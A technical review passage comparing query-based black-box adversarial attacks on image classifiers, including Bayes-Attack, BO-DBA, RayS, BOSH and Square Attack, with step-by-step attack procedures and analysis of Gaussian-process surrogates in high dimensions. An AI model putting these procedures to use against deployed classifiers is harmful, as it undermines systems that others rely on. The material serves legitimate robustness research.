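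Receiving scores can't itself hurt an attacker, who can always ignore everything but the label. The larger budget doesn't explain the reversal on VGG16-bn either. Successful label-only attacks there took 34 queries on average, so at most 17% of them can have needed 200 or more. The label-only attack must therefore have fooled at least 65% of the pictures within 200 queries, which is still more than the score-based attack did.

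The experiments also differ in other ways. The 2019 test used 10,000 pictures and the 2021 test no more than 1,000. The earlier attack chose among ten grid shapes, some with one value shared by all three colour channels, while the later one tuned the side length of a three-channel grid between 5 and 18 cells. The later attack also clips each proposal before the surrogate receives it. A surrogate fitted to a handful of scores in a space of hundreds of variables may also sometimes keep the search near a pattern that only looks promising, while spread-out queries test a new pattern each time.

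The comparison shows that an attacker can fool two of the three networks on most pictures without scores, using a surrogate that learns nothing about direction. It can't show how much scores help, because that would require running both objectives on the same pictures with the same grid and budget.

### Measuring a distance to the boundary

Zhang and Yu (2023), in *BO-DBA*, start from the same difficulty. A Gaussian process can't model the objective accurately, they point out, if it returns only −1 until an adversarial example turns up. Their solution is to search over directions instead of perturbations of a fixed size. For each direction, the attack measures how far the picture must move before its label changes:

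$$g(\delta')=\min\{\Delta>0:\ \text{the label of } x+\Delta\,\theta \text{ is wrong}\},\qquad \theta=\frac{S(\delta')}{\lVert S(\delta')\rVert}$$

Here $\delta'$ is the short list of numbers the attack searches over, $S$ is the rule that turns it into an image-sized pattern, and $\theta$ is that pattern scaled to length 1. The distance $g$ is a real number that varies with direction, so the surrogate can learn from it. The attack uses expected improvement to look for the direction with the smallest distance.

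Measuring each distance takes several queries. The attack first moves outward in equal steps until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the last interval to locate the boundary. (The published pseudocode swaps the two updates in the halving step.) Zhang and Yu don't give the average number of queries per distance. Suppose, for example, that the boundary is at 9, the step is 2 and the required precision is 0.1. The attack queries 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, then needs five halvings to narrow the interval from 2 to below 0.1. That is ten queries for one distance, so a budget of 300 would give 30 distances. The halvings can stop early because a surrogate can work with rough values, whereas an attack that estimates gradients from small differences needs precise ones.

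Ten halving queries return more information than ten queries that test whole perturbations, because a label is informative only when the attacker can't predict it. If a pattern has a 1% chance of fooling the classifier, the label carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A halving query, whose two outcomes are about equally likely, returns nearly 1 bit.

According to *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025), a label typically changes only when the image is at or near the decision boundary, so a label-only attack has to search only within that narrow region.

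Zhang and Yu tested BO-DBA on ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Within 1,000 queries, its typical perturbation was smaller than those of two other label-only attacks, HopSkipJump and OPT, the predecessor of Sign-OPT. It was still smaller after they added a detector that flags an image if simplifying it changes the prediction. They also report that BO-DBA converges within 200 queries and that existing methods need more than 15,000 to make perturbations as small, though they cite the HopSkipJump paper for the second figure.

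A harder test compared BO-DBA with score-based attacks that use Bayesian optimization, using 300 queries and an l-infinity limit of 16 brightness steps out of 255 (about 0.06). Each pair of attacks generated patterns by the same rule.

| Rule for generating patterns | Search dimension | BO-DBA (labels only) | Score-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural noise, as in Co and colleagues | 3 | 84% | 89% |
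| Enlarged coarse grid, as in Ru and colleagues | 48 | 29% | 51% |

Without the scores, the attack did 5 points worse with three variables and 22 points worse with 48. Zhang and Yu explain that BO-DBA uses so many queries to measure distances that it can't collect enough data to model the objective. At ten queries per distance, it would have 30 observations for 48 variables.

The pattern rule also had a large effect on BO-DBA's success rate. In a separate test, the rate was 87% with Perlin noise, 55% with nearest-neighbour copying and 27% with bilinear interpolation. The rules rank in the same order without the search: a single pattern from each, applied to many pictures, fooled the classifier on 26.9%, 11.9% and 4.7% of them respectively. Zhang and Yu don't report how the attack performs when it measures distances along random directions, so the surrogate's contribution is as uncertain here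 as in the label-only Bayes attack.

### Cheaper ways to compare directions

An attacker who wants only the best direction doesn't need to know the distance to the boundary along the bad ones. Chen and Gu use this in RayS, which considers only directions in which every pixel value moves by the same amount, up or down. The attack keeps the best direction so far and reverses the signs in one block of the image to get a new one. If the best distance is 7, it queries the new direction at distance 7. If the label hasn't changed there, the boundary lies farther away, and the attack discards the direction after one query. BO-DBA would have used ten queries to learn that the distance was 9. RayS measures the distance only if the label has changed, and it moves to smaller blocks as the search goes on.

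*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) compares search directions without precisely measuring their distances to the decision boundary. The attack reverses two different blocks to get two new directions and queries both at the best distance so far. If neither fools the classifier, it drops both. If only one does, that direction becomes the new best. If both do, the attack tries a shorter distance and continues until only one succeeds. It chooses the trial distances using the typical distribution of boundary distances, so it can find the better of two directions in four queries on average.

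Neither attack uses a surrogate, and an ordinary Gaussian process couldn't use most of these checks' results, because a failed check shows only that a distance is greater than 7, while the standard formulas need a value. Recent label-only work, such as *GuidedRay* (2026) on targeted attacks, still searches over directions. *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (Park, 2024) also saves queries, by guiding the search with a substitute network, and uses budgets of 100 and 250 queries.

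### Bayesian optimization around another attack

BOSH, the attack of Xiao and colleagues, uses a statistical model to choose where another label-only attack should start, because such attacks get stuck. On one MNIST image, about 400 runs of Sign-OPT from random starting directions ended with perturbations whose l2 lengths ranged from 1.36 to 1.55.

BOSH starts with 30 directions and improves each with Sign-OPT for a number of steps. It then discards the worst ones (successive halving) and replaces them with new directions proposed by a model. The model is a Tree Parzen Estimator instead of a Gaussian process. It divides all the directions tried so far into the best 20% and the rest, estimates the density of each group, and proposes directions that are common in the first group and rare in the second. Xiao and colleagues chose it because its computation grows linearly with the number of observations,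 while a Gaussian process's grows cubically. Like BO-DBA's model, it learns from measured distances to the boundary.

On 100 images per data set, BOSH found adversarial perturbations with an average l2 length of 0.91 on MNIST and 1.18 on ImageNet, compared with 1.07 and 1.43 for a single run of Sign-OPT. The MNIST experiments also measure how much each part of BOSH contributes.

| Method on MNIST | Average l2 length | Queries |
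|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT, one start | 1.07 | 25,456 |
| Sign-OPT, 30 random starts | 0.98 | 771,283 |
| Sign-OPT, 100 random starts | 0.91 | 2,567,382 |
| Successive halving only, 30 starts | 0.99 | 161,183 |
| BOSH, 30 starts | 0.91 | 252,014 |

Successive halving saves queries, but its perturbations are no smaller than those from 30 ordinary runs. The improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 comes from the directions the model proposes, and random starts needed ten times as many queries to match it. The model clearly learns something from labels here, but the attack uses about 250,000 queries, while the label-only Bayes attack allows 1,000.

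## When does the surrogate beat evolutionary and random search?

When the classifier returns scores, evolutionary and random search can compare two perturbations with one query each and keep the better one, without a statistical model. A surrogate is worth fitting only if it uses the same scores to choose better perturbations. Published results on this differ between targeted attacks on small images and untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

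### Targeted attacks against GenAttack and AutoZOOM

Ru and colleagues compared their attacks with GenAttack, which uses evolutionary search, and AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients. Each attack had a budget of 1,000 queries on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet. The third measure in the table is calculated from the published success rates and average query counts, and it counts each failed attack as using the full budget.

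| Data set | Measure | ADDGP-BO | GP-BO | GenAttack | AutoZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Success rate | 97% | 82% | 92% | 99% |
| MNIST | Median queries, successes only | 46 | 42 | 146 | 229 |
| MNIST | Average queries, failures as 1,000 | 122 | 243 | 280 | 272 |
| CIFAR-10 | Success rate | 87% | 72% | 68% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median queries, successes only | 154 | 141 | 246 | 102 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average queries, failures as 1,000 | 323 | 417 | 544 | 679 |
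| ImageNet | Success rate | 60% | 16% | 12% | 2% |
| ImageNet | Median queries, successes only | 1,247 | 1,113 | 1,354 | 1,451 |
| ImageNet | Average queries, failures as 2,000 | 1,524 | 1,877 | 1,912 | 1,989 |

ZOO, the oldest gradient-estimating attack in the test, succeeded on 1% of attacks on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet.

The additive surrogate clearly beat GenAttack on all three data sets, but the plain surrogate, GP-BO, did not. GP-BO succeeded less often than GenAttack on MNIST and only 4 points more often on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet the two attacks had 8 and 6 successes out of 50. When GP-BO succeeded, it was quicker, with a median of 42 queries on MNIST compared with 146 for GenAttack, but it got stuck on more of the other images. A Gaussian process alone therefore saved queries on the easier images, but the higher success rates required the additive kernel or the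 learned grid.

The search grid also affects this comparison. In the smaller test on 27 CIFAR-10 images, with 192 variables, GenAttack succeeded on 67% of attacks, compared with 52% for the plain surrogate and 75% for the additive one, ADDGP-BO. With 768 variables, GenAttack rose to 79% and ADDGP-BO to 87%. On seven MNIST images with 196 variables, GenAttack and ADDGP-BO had similar success rates (97% and 98%), but GenAttack's median successful attack took 184 queries and ADDGP-BO's took 34.

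Ru and colleagues then let the rivals run on until they matched the best surrogate attack.

| Data set | Success rate to match | Best surrogate attack | GenAttack | AutoZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98% | 833 | 3,500 | 800 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | about 890 | 5,141 | 3,880 |
| ImageNet | 60% | 1,985 | 4,711 | 19,451 |

For GenAttack on MNIST, the paper's text gives 2,500 and a figure caption gives 3,500, but only 3,500 fits the 24% ratio that the text also states. AutoZOOM matched the surrogate on MNIST, although its typical success there took three times as many queries as GP-BO-auto-dr's. The surrogate's entries are the query counts of its last successes, so each depends on one difficult image. This makes the exact ratios unreliable, but a factor of 2.4 over GenAttack and nearly 10 over AutoZOOM on ImageNet is too large for one image to explain.

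GenAttack seems to have had a fair test. Ru and colleagues chose a budget of 1,000 queries because it was slightly above the median that GenAttack's designers had reported on the two small data sets. In this test GenAttack succeeded in far fewer queries than that, and on ImageNet it used the same enlargement as the surrogate attacks.

AutoZOOM's low success rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are harder to interpret. It first looks for any adversarial example, then spends its remaining queries reducing the perturbation's l2 length. Ru and colleagues, however, counted a success only if the final perturbation met an l-infinity limit, which caps the change to any single value. They say AutoZOOM still had an advantage because it could exceed the limit at certain pixels. But an attack that doesn't aim for the l-infinity limit will also miss it more often, and this should matter most where the limit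 is tight. AutoZOOM did well under MNIST's limit of 0.3 and badly under the limit of 0.05 on the other two data sets, which the difference in objectives explains at least as well as a weak search does.

Ru and colleagues also did not compare against the strongest attacks available, since they did not test Parsimonious, the combinatorial attack of Moon and colleagues. They give no reason, noting only that Parsimonious focuses mostly on the easier, untargeted setting.

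### Untargeted attacks with 200 queries

Shukla and colleagues did include Parsimonious, along with NES and Bandits, when they tested Bayes-Attack on 10,000 ImageNet images under an l-infinity limit of 0.05. The table shows their results at 200 queries. The last column again counts each failed attack as using the full budget.

| Target classifier | Attack | Success rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, failures as 200 |
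|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | NES | 15.20% | 152 | 193 |
| ResNet50 | Bandits | 56.59% | 44 | 112 |
| ResNet50 | Parsimonious | 72.26% | 79 | 113 |
| ResNet50 | Bayes-Attack | 74.16% | 17 | 64 |
| Inception-v3 | NES | 20.27% | 152 | 190 |
| Inception-v3 | Bandits | 66.44% | 40 | 94 |
| Inception-v3 | Parsimonious | 70.75% | 80 | 115 |
| Inception-v3 | Bayes-Attack | 81.60% | 13 | 47 |
| VGG16-bn | NES | 16.41% | 152 | 192 |
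| VGG16-bn | Bandits | 62.10% | 45 | 104 |
| VGG16-bn | Parsimonious | 60.16% | 84 | 130 |
| VGG16-bn | Bayes-Attack | 62.95% | 22 | 88 |

Bayes-Attack leads on every classifier, but the gap is large only on Inception-v3. It leads Parsimonious by 1.9 points on ResNet50 and Bandits by 0.85 points on VGG16-bn. The VGG16-bn lead is about what chance would produce between two samples of 10,000 images.

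Shukla and colleagues instead emphasize the query count, reporting that Bayes-Attack needs 80% fewer queries on average than Parsimonious. That figure covers only successful attacks. If each failure is counted as 200 queries, the saving is still 43% on ResNet50, 59% on Inception-v3 and 32% on VGG16-bn.

NES does worst mostly because its batches of 100 queries allow only two steps within the budget. Its average of 152 queries means that just under half of its successes came after the first batch and the rest after the second. Shukla and colleagues used the published batch size for NES and the published settings for Bandits and Parsimonious, all chosen for budgets of thousands of queries, but they chose Bayes-Attack's settings through trials on a small validation set. NES with batches of ten might have done better at 200 queries, but the comparison didn't include it.

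Bayes-Attack's lead also disappears as the budget grows. On ResNet50 and VGG16-bn, it stayed ahead of Bandits and NES beyond 200 queries, but Parsimonious and Bandits both overtook it above 1,000. This may be partly because Bayes-Attack uses a fixed grid of a few hundred cells and can't produce a finer pattern, while Parsimonious moves to finer squares once it has exhausted the coarse ones.

The Inception-v3 results also need some caution because the success rates are higher than other papers' results imply. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko and colleagues reran Bandits on Inception-v3 with the same limit and found a median of 218 queries among successes, so it had fooled fewer than half of the pictures after 200. Shukla and colleagues report 66% for the same attack at that point. Similarly, Parsimonious has a published median of 237 queries on Inception-v3 but a success rate of 71% within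 200 here. Something made this test easier for every attack, perhaps the way the pictures were prepared. Comparisons within the table are still fair, but its Inception-v3 figures are not comparable with those from other papers.

### How Square Attack works

Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack uses the same scores as Bayes-Attack but doesn't fit a model. It starts from a random pattern and changes one randomly chosen square at a time.

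1. Paint the whole picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, each colour channel moves up or down by the full limit $\epsilon$, at random. Query the result.
2. Choose the side length of the next square from a fixed schedule.
3. Place a square of that size at a random position. For each colour channel, draw one sign at random and move every value in the square by $2\epsilon$ in that direction.
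4. Cut back any change larger than $\epsilon$, and any value outside the range from 0 to 1. Query the result.
5. If the margin (the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class) has fallen, keep the new perturbation. Otherwise return to the previous one.
6. Stop if the margin is below zero. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The step of $2\epsilon$ followed by clipping puts the whole square at the same limit in each channel. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, a step of +0.10 moves a perturbation value of −0.05 to +0.05. It moves a value already at +0.05 to 0.15, and clipping returns it to +0.05. Apart from pixels close to pure black or white, every perturbation value therefore stays at $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ throughout the attack.

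Take a grey picture of 4 by 4 pixels, with plus and minus standing for the two limits. The attack starts with the stripes on the left and draws a 2 by 2 square in the middle of the top two rows, with a plus sign:

$$\begin{pmatrix}+&-&-&+\\+&-&-&+\\+&-&-&+\\+&-&-&+\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}+&+&+&+\\+&+&+&+\\+&-&-&+\\+&-&-&+\end{pmatrix}$$

If a random search attack tries a new pattern and the margin falls from 1.25 to 0.90, it keeps the pattern. If it then tries a minus square in the bottom left corner and the margin rises to 1.10, it discards the square. It keeps no record of the failure, so it may later draw the same square again. A surrogate would store the 1.10 and use it to predict the margins of similar patterns. The Gaussian process has an advantage over random search only if this stored information helps it choose better queries.

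The schedule sets the share of the image that one square covers. On ImageNet it starts at 5%, a 50-by-50-pixel square in a 224-by-224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the share halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations, and four more times after that. The side length falls to 35 pixels after 10 iterations, 25 after 50 and 18 after 200. The attack stretches or compresses the schedule to fit other budgets.

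Squares suit these networks because the first layers process small square windows of the picture. If an attacker can change only a fixed number of pixels, a square arrangement completely fills the most windows. Using the same sign throughout the square helps because neighbouring gradients tend to be similar, which is also why copied blocks help Bayes-Attack. If every gradient in a 50 by 50 square is equal, 2,500 changes of the same sign all push the margin in one direction. With independent random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the net effect is typically that of about 50 pixels.

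Andriushchenko and colleagues changed one choice at a time to see how much each matters, using 1,000 images and ResNet-50. Every version below fooled the network on every image within 10,000 queries.

| Version of the attack | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 73 | 11 |
| Horizontal stripes at the start | 83 | 18 |
| Independent random signs at the start | 91 | 26 |
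| Rectangles in place of squares | 93 | 16 |
| Squares with an independent sign for every pixel | 153 | 15 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per channel | 339 | 53 |
| Scattered pixels, independent signs | 401 | 48 |

The shape of the change makes the largest difference. Scattering the same number of pixels over the picture raises the average number of queries from 73 to 339. The starting pattern mainly affects the median, which matters more to an attacker with a small budget. Starting with vertical stripes instead of random signs cuts the median from 26 to 11.

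The attack is not sensitive to its one setting, the starting share. For values between 1.25% and 40%, it averaged fewer than 140 queries, with a median below 20. Bayes-Attack, however, needs a grid size suited to each target classifier.

### Square Attack against Bayes-Attack

In a supplement, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare Square Attack with Bayes-Attack at small budgets. They use results that Bayes-Attack's designers sent them, which removes the usual worry that a rival ran with poor settings. For budgets below 200 queries, they report that Square Attack's success rate was about 20% higher on all three networks.

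Their other results on VGG16-bn confirm this. Square Attack fooled that network on all 1,000 images, using 31 queries on average. If more than about 15% of the images had needed over 200 queries, the average would have been higher than 31. Square Attack therefore succeeded on at least 84% of the images within 200 queries, compared with 62.95% for Bayes-Attack.

The claim can't hold in that form on Inception-v3, where Bayes-Attack's published success rate at 200 queries is 81.60%. A lead of 20 percentage points would put Square Attack above 100%, and a relative lead of 20% would require 98%. The two papers' query counts suggest a closer contest. Square Attack took a median of 24 queries on Inception-v3, while Bayes-Attack's average of 13 over its successes implies that it had fooled at least half of all the pictures by query 25. This near tie probably makes Bayes-Attack look better than it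 is, because the Inception-v3 test of Shukla and colleagues seems to have been much easier. Still, it leaves Square Attack's lead well supported on VGG16-bn, plausible on ResNet50 and unclear on Inception-v3.

In this test, an evolutionary attack also had a success rate close to that of Bayes-Attack at small budgets, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues, though Square Attack beat both. Meunier and colleagues had published the evolutionary attack as one of several evolution strategies that adjust the signs or sizes of square tiles. It chooses only between the two limits, and it needed a median of 20 queries on Inception-v3, 20 on ResNet-50 and 2 on VGG16-bn.

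On untargeted ImageNet attacks, a 1960s method with well-chosen random changes does better than Bayesian optimization on at least one network, and probably two. Shukla and colleagues recommended Bayesian optimization as a standard baseline for this setting.

### How many of the successes were random draws?

Bayes-Attack's median successful attack took 6 queries on all three networks, and the first five queries are random. In Shukla and colleagues' pseudocode, the attack enters its main loop without checking whether any of those five perturbations fooled the classifier, so the earliest success it can report is at query 6. If the second random perturbation fooled the classifier, the attack would still report success at query 6 or slightly later, once the surrogate had proposed a point that also worked.

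A median equal to the lowest possible value means that at least half of the successes came at the first opportunity. These early successes cover at least 37% of all pictures on ResNet50, 41% on Inception-v3 and 31% on VGG16-bn. On these pictures the surrogate chose at most one query, based on five data points in a space of up to 972 variables.

The random starts are strong on their own because clipping sends about 96% of their values to the limit. Each start is therefore almost exactly a random pattern of full-strength coloured blocks. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried a similar starting pattern of random squares in their own attack, and it needed only 17 more queries on average than stripes.

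A simple calculation shows when random patterns are enough. If each independent draw fools the classifier with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $n$ draws succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per draw | 6 draws | 200 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.6% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 0.06% | 2% | 10% |

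In the first row, a surrogate can't raise the success rate at 200 queries because blind guessing already succeeds. It can still reduce the average number of queries, but only from about ten to perhaps five or six. In the third row, guessing fails on 82% of the pictures, so an attack that learns which cells matter could do much better.

Untargeted ImageNet attacks at a limit of 0.05 appear to belong largely in the first row. Zhang and Yu applied a single pattern of copied blocks to many pictures, at a slightly larger limit of 0.06, and fooled the classifier on 11.9% of them. If every picture had an 11.9% chance of being fooled on each draw, six draws would fool 53%. The true share would be lower, since some pictures are vulnerable to many patterns and others to almost none.

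Random search can match Bayes-Attack's published results on ResNet50 if some pictures are much easier to fool than others. Suppose half of the pictures have a 30% chance of being fooled by any one random pattern, another 24% have a 2.5% chance, and the remaining 26% are never fooled. Random search with 200 queries, reporting no success before query 6, would then succeed on 74% of the pictures, with a median of 6 queries and an average of 17, the same as Bayes-Attack's figures. This made-up mixture has enough free parameters to fit almost any three results, so it is no evidence that the surrogate had no effect, but it does mean that the success rate, median and average can't show that it had one.

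The result on VGG16-bn is less favorable to Bayes-Attack. Square Attack's median query count there is 1, so its random stripes fooled the network on at least half of the pictures before any search began. Bayes-Attack reached a 62.95% success rate after 200 queries. The grids that Shukla and colleagues tried can't represent stripes that change from one pixel column to the next, because even the smallest cells are 7 pixels wide. The coarse grid was supposed to keep the useful perturbations and drop the rest, but on this network it also excluded these effective stripes.

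### Where the surrogate must have contributed

The targeted attacks of Ru and colleagues give better evidence for the surrogate. GP-BO and ADDGP-BO searched the same grid and enlarged it the same way, differing only in the surrogate and the acquisition score computed from it. Changing the kernel raised the success rate sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which would not have happened if the queries had been little better than random patterns. Some of the gain may have come from the additive score favoring the perturbation limits more strongly, which requires no learning from the classifier's outputs. But a random full-strength pattern rarely produces one particular class out of a thousand, so an attack that succeeds on 30 of 50 such targets is very likely learning from those outputs.

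The later label-only attack by Shukla and colleagues offers a second, rough comparison with random sampling, because its surrogate does not learn which direction to search. Despite a larger budget, it fell far short of the score-based Bayes-Attack on Inception-v3, but it did better on VGG16-bn. Scores apparently helped a great deal on Inception-v3 and not at all on VGG16-bn, but the two tests used different images and grids, and the score-based Inception-v3 test looks unusually easy.

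Co and colleagues compared Bayesian optimization with random search in their Perlin noise experiment. Random parameters almost matched the success rate of Bayesian optimization but took about four times as many queries. This is expected when most images are easy to fool. It is little evidence about a grid with hundreds of variables, where the surrogate has to learn far more from the same number of queries.

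### The missing control

Neither Shukla and colleagues nor Ru and colleagues include an attack that draws random patterns from the same grid as the Bayesian attack. For each picture, this attack would set every grid cell to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random, enlarge the grid by the same rule and query the classifier, repeating until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Every query would count, including the first. Both attacks would use the same pictures, grid, perturbation limit and query budget. The experiment would be easy to run, because 1,000 pictures with 200 queries each take at most 200,000 queries to a network that the researchers can run themselves.

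A second control would separate the value of the scores from the value of the Gaussian process. It would start from one random pattern on the same grid, reverse the sign of one randomly chosen cell or group of cells at a time, and keep each change that improves the objective. If this search did as well as Bayes-Attack, the scores would be useful but the Gaussian process would add nothing. Square Attack is close to this control, but its squares can lie anywhere and change size during the attack, so its lead over Bayes-Attack combines the effects of the search method and a richer set of patterns.

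Given the median of 6, the first control, random drawing, should come within a few points of Bayes-Attack on ResNet50 and VGG16-bn for untargeted attacks at the usual limit. It should fail badly on targeted attacks. The result of the second control, sign-flipping, is hard to predict. Sign-flipping would make steady progress if the objective were linear over the 588 cells, but each query tests only one cell, while a Gaussian process can in principle learn about many cells from one query.

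### Harder attacks within a few thousand queries

Square Attack's targeted results let us compare ADDGP-BO with stronger attacks than GenAttack and AutoZOOM. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Inception-v3 on 1,000 images, each with a random target class, and allowed 100,000 queries. They used the same l-infinity limit of 0.05 that Ru and colleagues used on ImageNet.

| Targeted attack on Inception-v3 | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
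|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 100% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| Evolution strategy of Meunier and colleagues | 100% | 6,662 | 4,692 |
| Parsimonious | 100% | 7,184 | 5,116 |
| SignHunter | 98.9% | 8,814 | 5,481 |
| Bandits | 92.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 |

SignHunter, by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, estimates only the signs of the gradient, first for the whole image and then for smaller parts.

Square Attack had not fooled half of the images after 2,859 queries, while ADDGP-BO, which uses an additive surrogate, fooled 30 of 50 within 1,985. On these figures, ADDGP-BO is ahead of every other method in the table at about 2,000 queries, including the one that beat Bayes-Attack on untargeted attacks.

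This comparison is rough. Fifty pictures leave a wide margin of error. If Square Attack's true success rate at 1,985 queries were just under 50%, an equally good attack would still reach 30 successes out of 50 about one time in ten. If it were 40%, that would happen about three times in a thousand. The pictures and targets also differ, although Ru and colleagues' network takes pictures of the same size as Inception-v3. Square Attack ran on a schedule for 100,000 queries, which started with squares covering 1% of the picture and shrank them ten times more slowly than in the untargeted tests. A schedule for 2,000 queries might have succeeded in fewer queries.

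For targeted attacks, Square Attack minimizes the cross-entropy loss instead of using the margin between the target class and its strongest rival. The margin worked poorly, and Andriushchenko and colleagues suspect that the strongest rival keeps changing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so successive changes to the image cancel each other. Cross-entropy takes every class into account, and minimizing it raises the target's probability. The margin could also make a surrogate less accurate, because it has kinks where the strongest rival changes, and a smooth kernel fits kinks poorly.

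Smaller perturbation limits also make the attack harder. At a limit of 4 brightness steps out of 255, less than a third of the usual one, a person can't see the changes. Square Attack's median on untargeted attacks rose to 115 queries on VGG, 213 on ResNet-50 and 391 on Inception-v3 at this limit. Within 10,000 queries, it still fooled the first two networks on more than 99% of the pictures and Inception-v3 on 94.6%. An attacker with 200 queries would succeed on roughly half of the pictures, and few of those successes could come from the first handful of random patterns. Good results there would therefore be better evidence that a surrogate helps, but Shukla and colleagues tested Bayes-Attack on ImageNet only at a limit of 0.05.

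## What happens to the surrogate as the dimension grows?

When random patterns rarely succeed, the surrogate is useful only if each query result improves its predictions for perturbations the attacker hasn't tried. How much they improve depends on how far apart the perturbations are, measured in length scales, and distances grow with the number of variables.

Suppose each variable runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is the largest change the limit allows. The squared difference between two random values in that range is 2/3 on average, so two random perturbations with $D$ variables lie about $\sqrt{2D/3}$ apart. The table gives the Matérn-5/2 covariance at that distance, with a prior variance of 1.

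| Variables | Typical distance | Covariance, length scale 1 | Covariance, length scale $\sqrt{D}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.009 | 0.63 |
| 48 | 5.7 | 0.0002 | 0.63 |
| 588 | 19.8 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.63 |
| 972 | 25.5 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.63 |

On Bayes-Attack's largest grid, with 972 variables, a length scale of 1 makes the covariance between two typical perturbations smaller than floating-point rounding error, so querying one doesn't change the surrogate's prediction for the other. With a length scale of $\sqrt{972}$, about 31, the same two perturbations are only 0.82 length scales apart, and the result for one strongly affects the prediction for the other.

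### Where the limit of 20 variables came from

Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024), in *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, argue that the length scales people assume cause the trouble, rather than the dimension itself. They measured how much a set of queries can reveal about the objective under a given kernel:

$$I=\tfrac12\log\left|\,\mathbf{I}+K/\sigma^2\right|$$

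Here $K$ is the covariance matrix of the queries, $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The value is highest when the queries are independent. A surrogate that stays near this maximum after many queries still can't predict most of the search space.

They used the squared-exponential kernel, a smoother relative of the Matérn, and set its length scale to half the width of the range, like the length scale of 1 in the table. With 18 variables, the surrogate needed about 3,000 queries before its information differed visibly from the independent case. With 24 variables, 5,000 queries were not enough. These results match the old rule that Bayesian optimization handles about 20 variables.

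When the queries are nearly independent, expected improvement doesn't scatter new ones across the unexplored space. It stays close to the best point so far. Hvarfner and colleagues prove that the correlation $\rho$ between the next query and the best earlier one satisfies

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}}\;\ge\;\frac{f^*-c}{\sigma_f}$$

where $f^*$ is the best value, $c$ the prior mean and $\sigma_f$ the prior standard deviation. If the best value is two standard deviations above the mean, $\rho$ is at least 0.75. With a length scale of 1, the next query then lies within about 0.63 of the best one, in a space where random points are 25.5 apart. Spread evenly over 972 variables, that move changes each by about 1% of its range. The upper confidence bound with a multiplier of 2 does much the same, because its score peaks at a correlation of 0.71. An attack with such short length scales would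 spend its budget on near-copies of its best random pattern.

High-dimensional searches do not necessarily waste their queries at the boundary, contrary to the common view. According to Hvarfner and colleagues, boundary queries can still occur when the fitted surrogate gives some variables very long length scales and so treats them as irrelevant.

### Length scales that grow with the dimension

Their remedy keeps the ordinary Gaussian process and changes the prior on its length scales:

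$$\log \ell_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\sqrt2+\tfrac12\log D,\;3\right)$$

Adding $\tfrac12\log D$ to the logarithm of the typical length scale multiplies that length scale by $\sqrt D$, which matches how distances between random points grow with dimension. At the prior's most probable length scale, two random points have a covariance of about 0.14 in any dimension. The fit can still shorten a length scale if the data show that a variable matters. Hvarfner and colleagues also fix the prior variance at 1, because refitting the variance tends to shrink it and keep the search close to the best point found so far.

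The method came first on three of five test tasks, which had 124 to 6,392 variables and included designing a car and controlling simulated robots. It lost to SAASBO, which assumes that few variables matter, on the car design, and on an 888-variable robot task it lost to a method whose first queries landed near the centre of the search space. On a task with 388 variables, the fitted length scales did not reliably identify the three important variables after 250 queries, but the search still did well.

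The fit also depends on the starting length scale. In *Standard Gaussian Process is All You Need for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that with a starting length scale of 0.693, the squared-exponential kernel consistently failed to train during optimization, while the Matérn kernel kept usable gradients. With 972 variables in a unit cube, the covariance between two random points at that length scale is about 10⁻⁷³ under the squared-exponential kernel and 10⁻¹⁵ under the Matérn-5/2. The slope of the marginal likelihood depends on these covariances, so under the squared-exponential kernel it is effectively zero, and gradient ascent leaves the length scale at its starting value.

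Papenmeier, Poloczek and Nardi (2025), in *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, show the same failure on a 1,000-variable function drawn from a Gaussian process. Maximum likelihood left the length scales at their starting value. With the prior of Hvarfner and colleagues, the length scales first moved toward the prior's most probable value, then settled between it and the true value.

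Bayes-Attack and the attacks of Ru and colleagues all use the Matérn kernel, so they are less prone to this failure. Ru and colleagues also compare 5,000 settings before starting gradient ascent, which protects against a bad start as long as some of them have long enough length scales.

### When a linear surrogate is enough

Long length scales make the queries informative, but they also make the surrogate simpler. Consider perturbations whose values are all at −1 or +1, as most of Bayes-Attack's starting values are after clipping. With a length scale of $\sqrt D$, the squared-exponential kernel between two of them becomes

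$$k(\delta,\delta')=e^{-1}e^{c}=\frac1e\left(1+c+\frac{c^2}{2}+\dots\right),\qquad c=\frac{\delta\cdot\delta'}{D}$$

The number $c$ is the share of values on which the two patterns agree minus the share on which they disagree. For random patterns over 972 variables, $c$ is typically about ±0.03, so the term in $c$ is around 0.03 in size and the next term is only 0.0005. The constant term and the term in $c$ together are the kernel of Bayesian linear regression. So until the queries start to cluster, a surrogate with equal, long length scales is nearly a linear model of the grid values.

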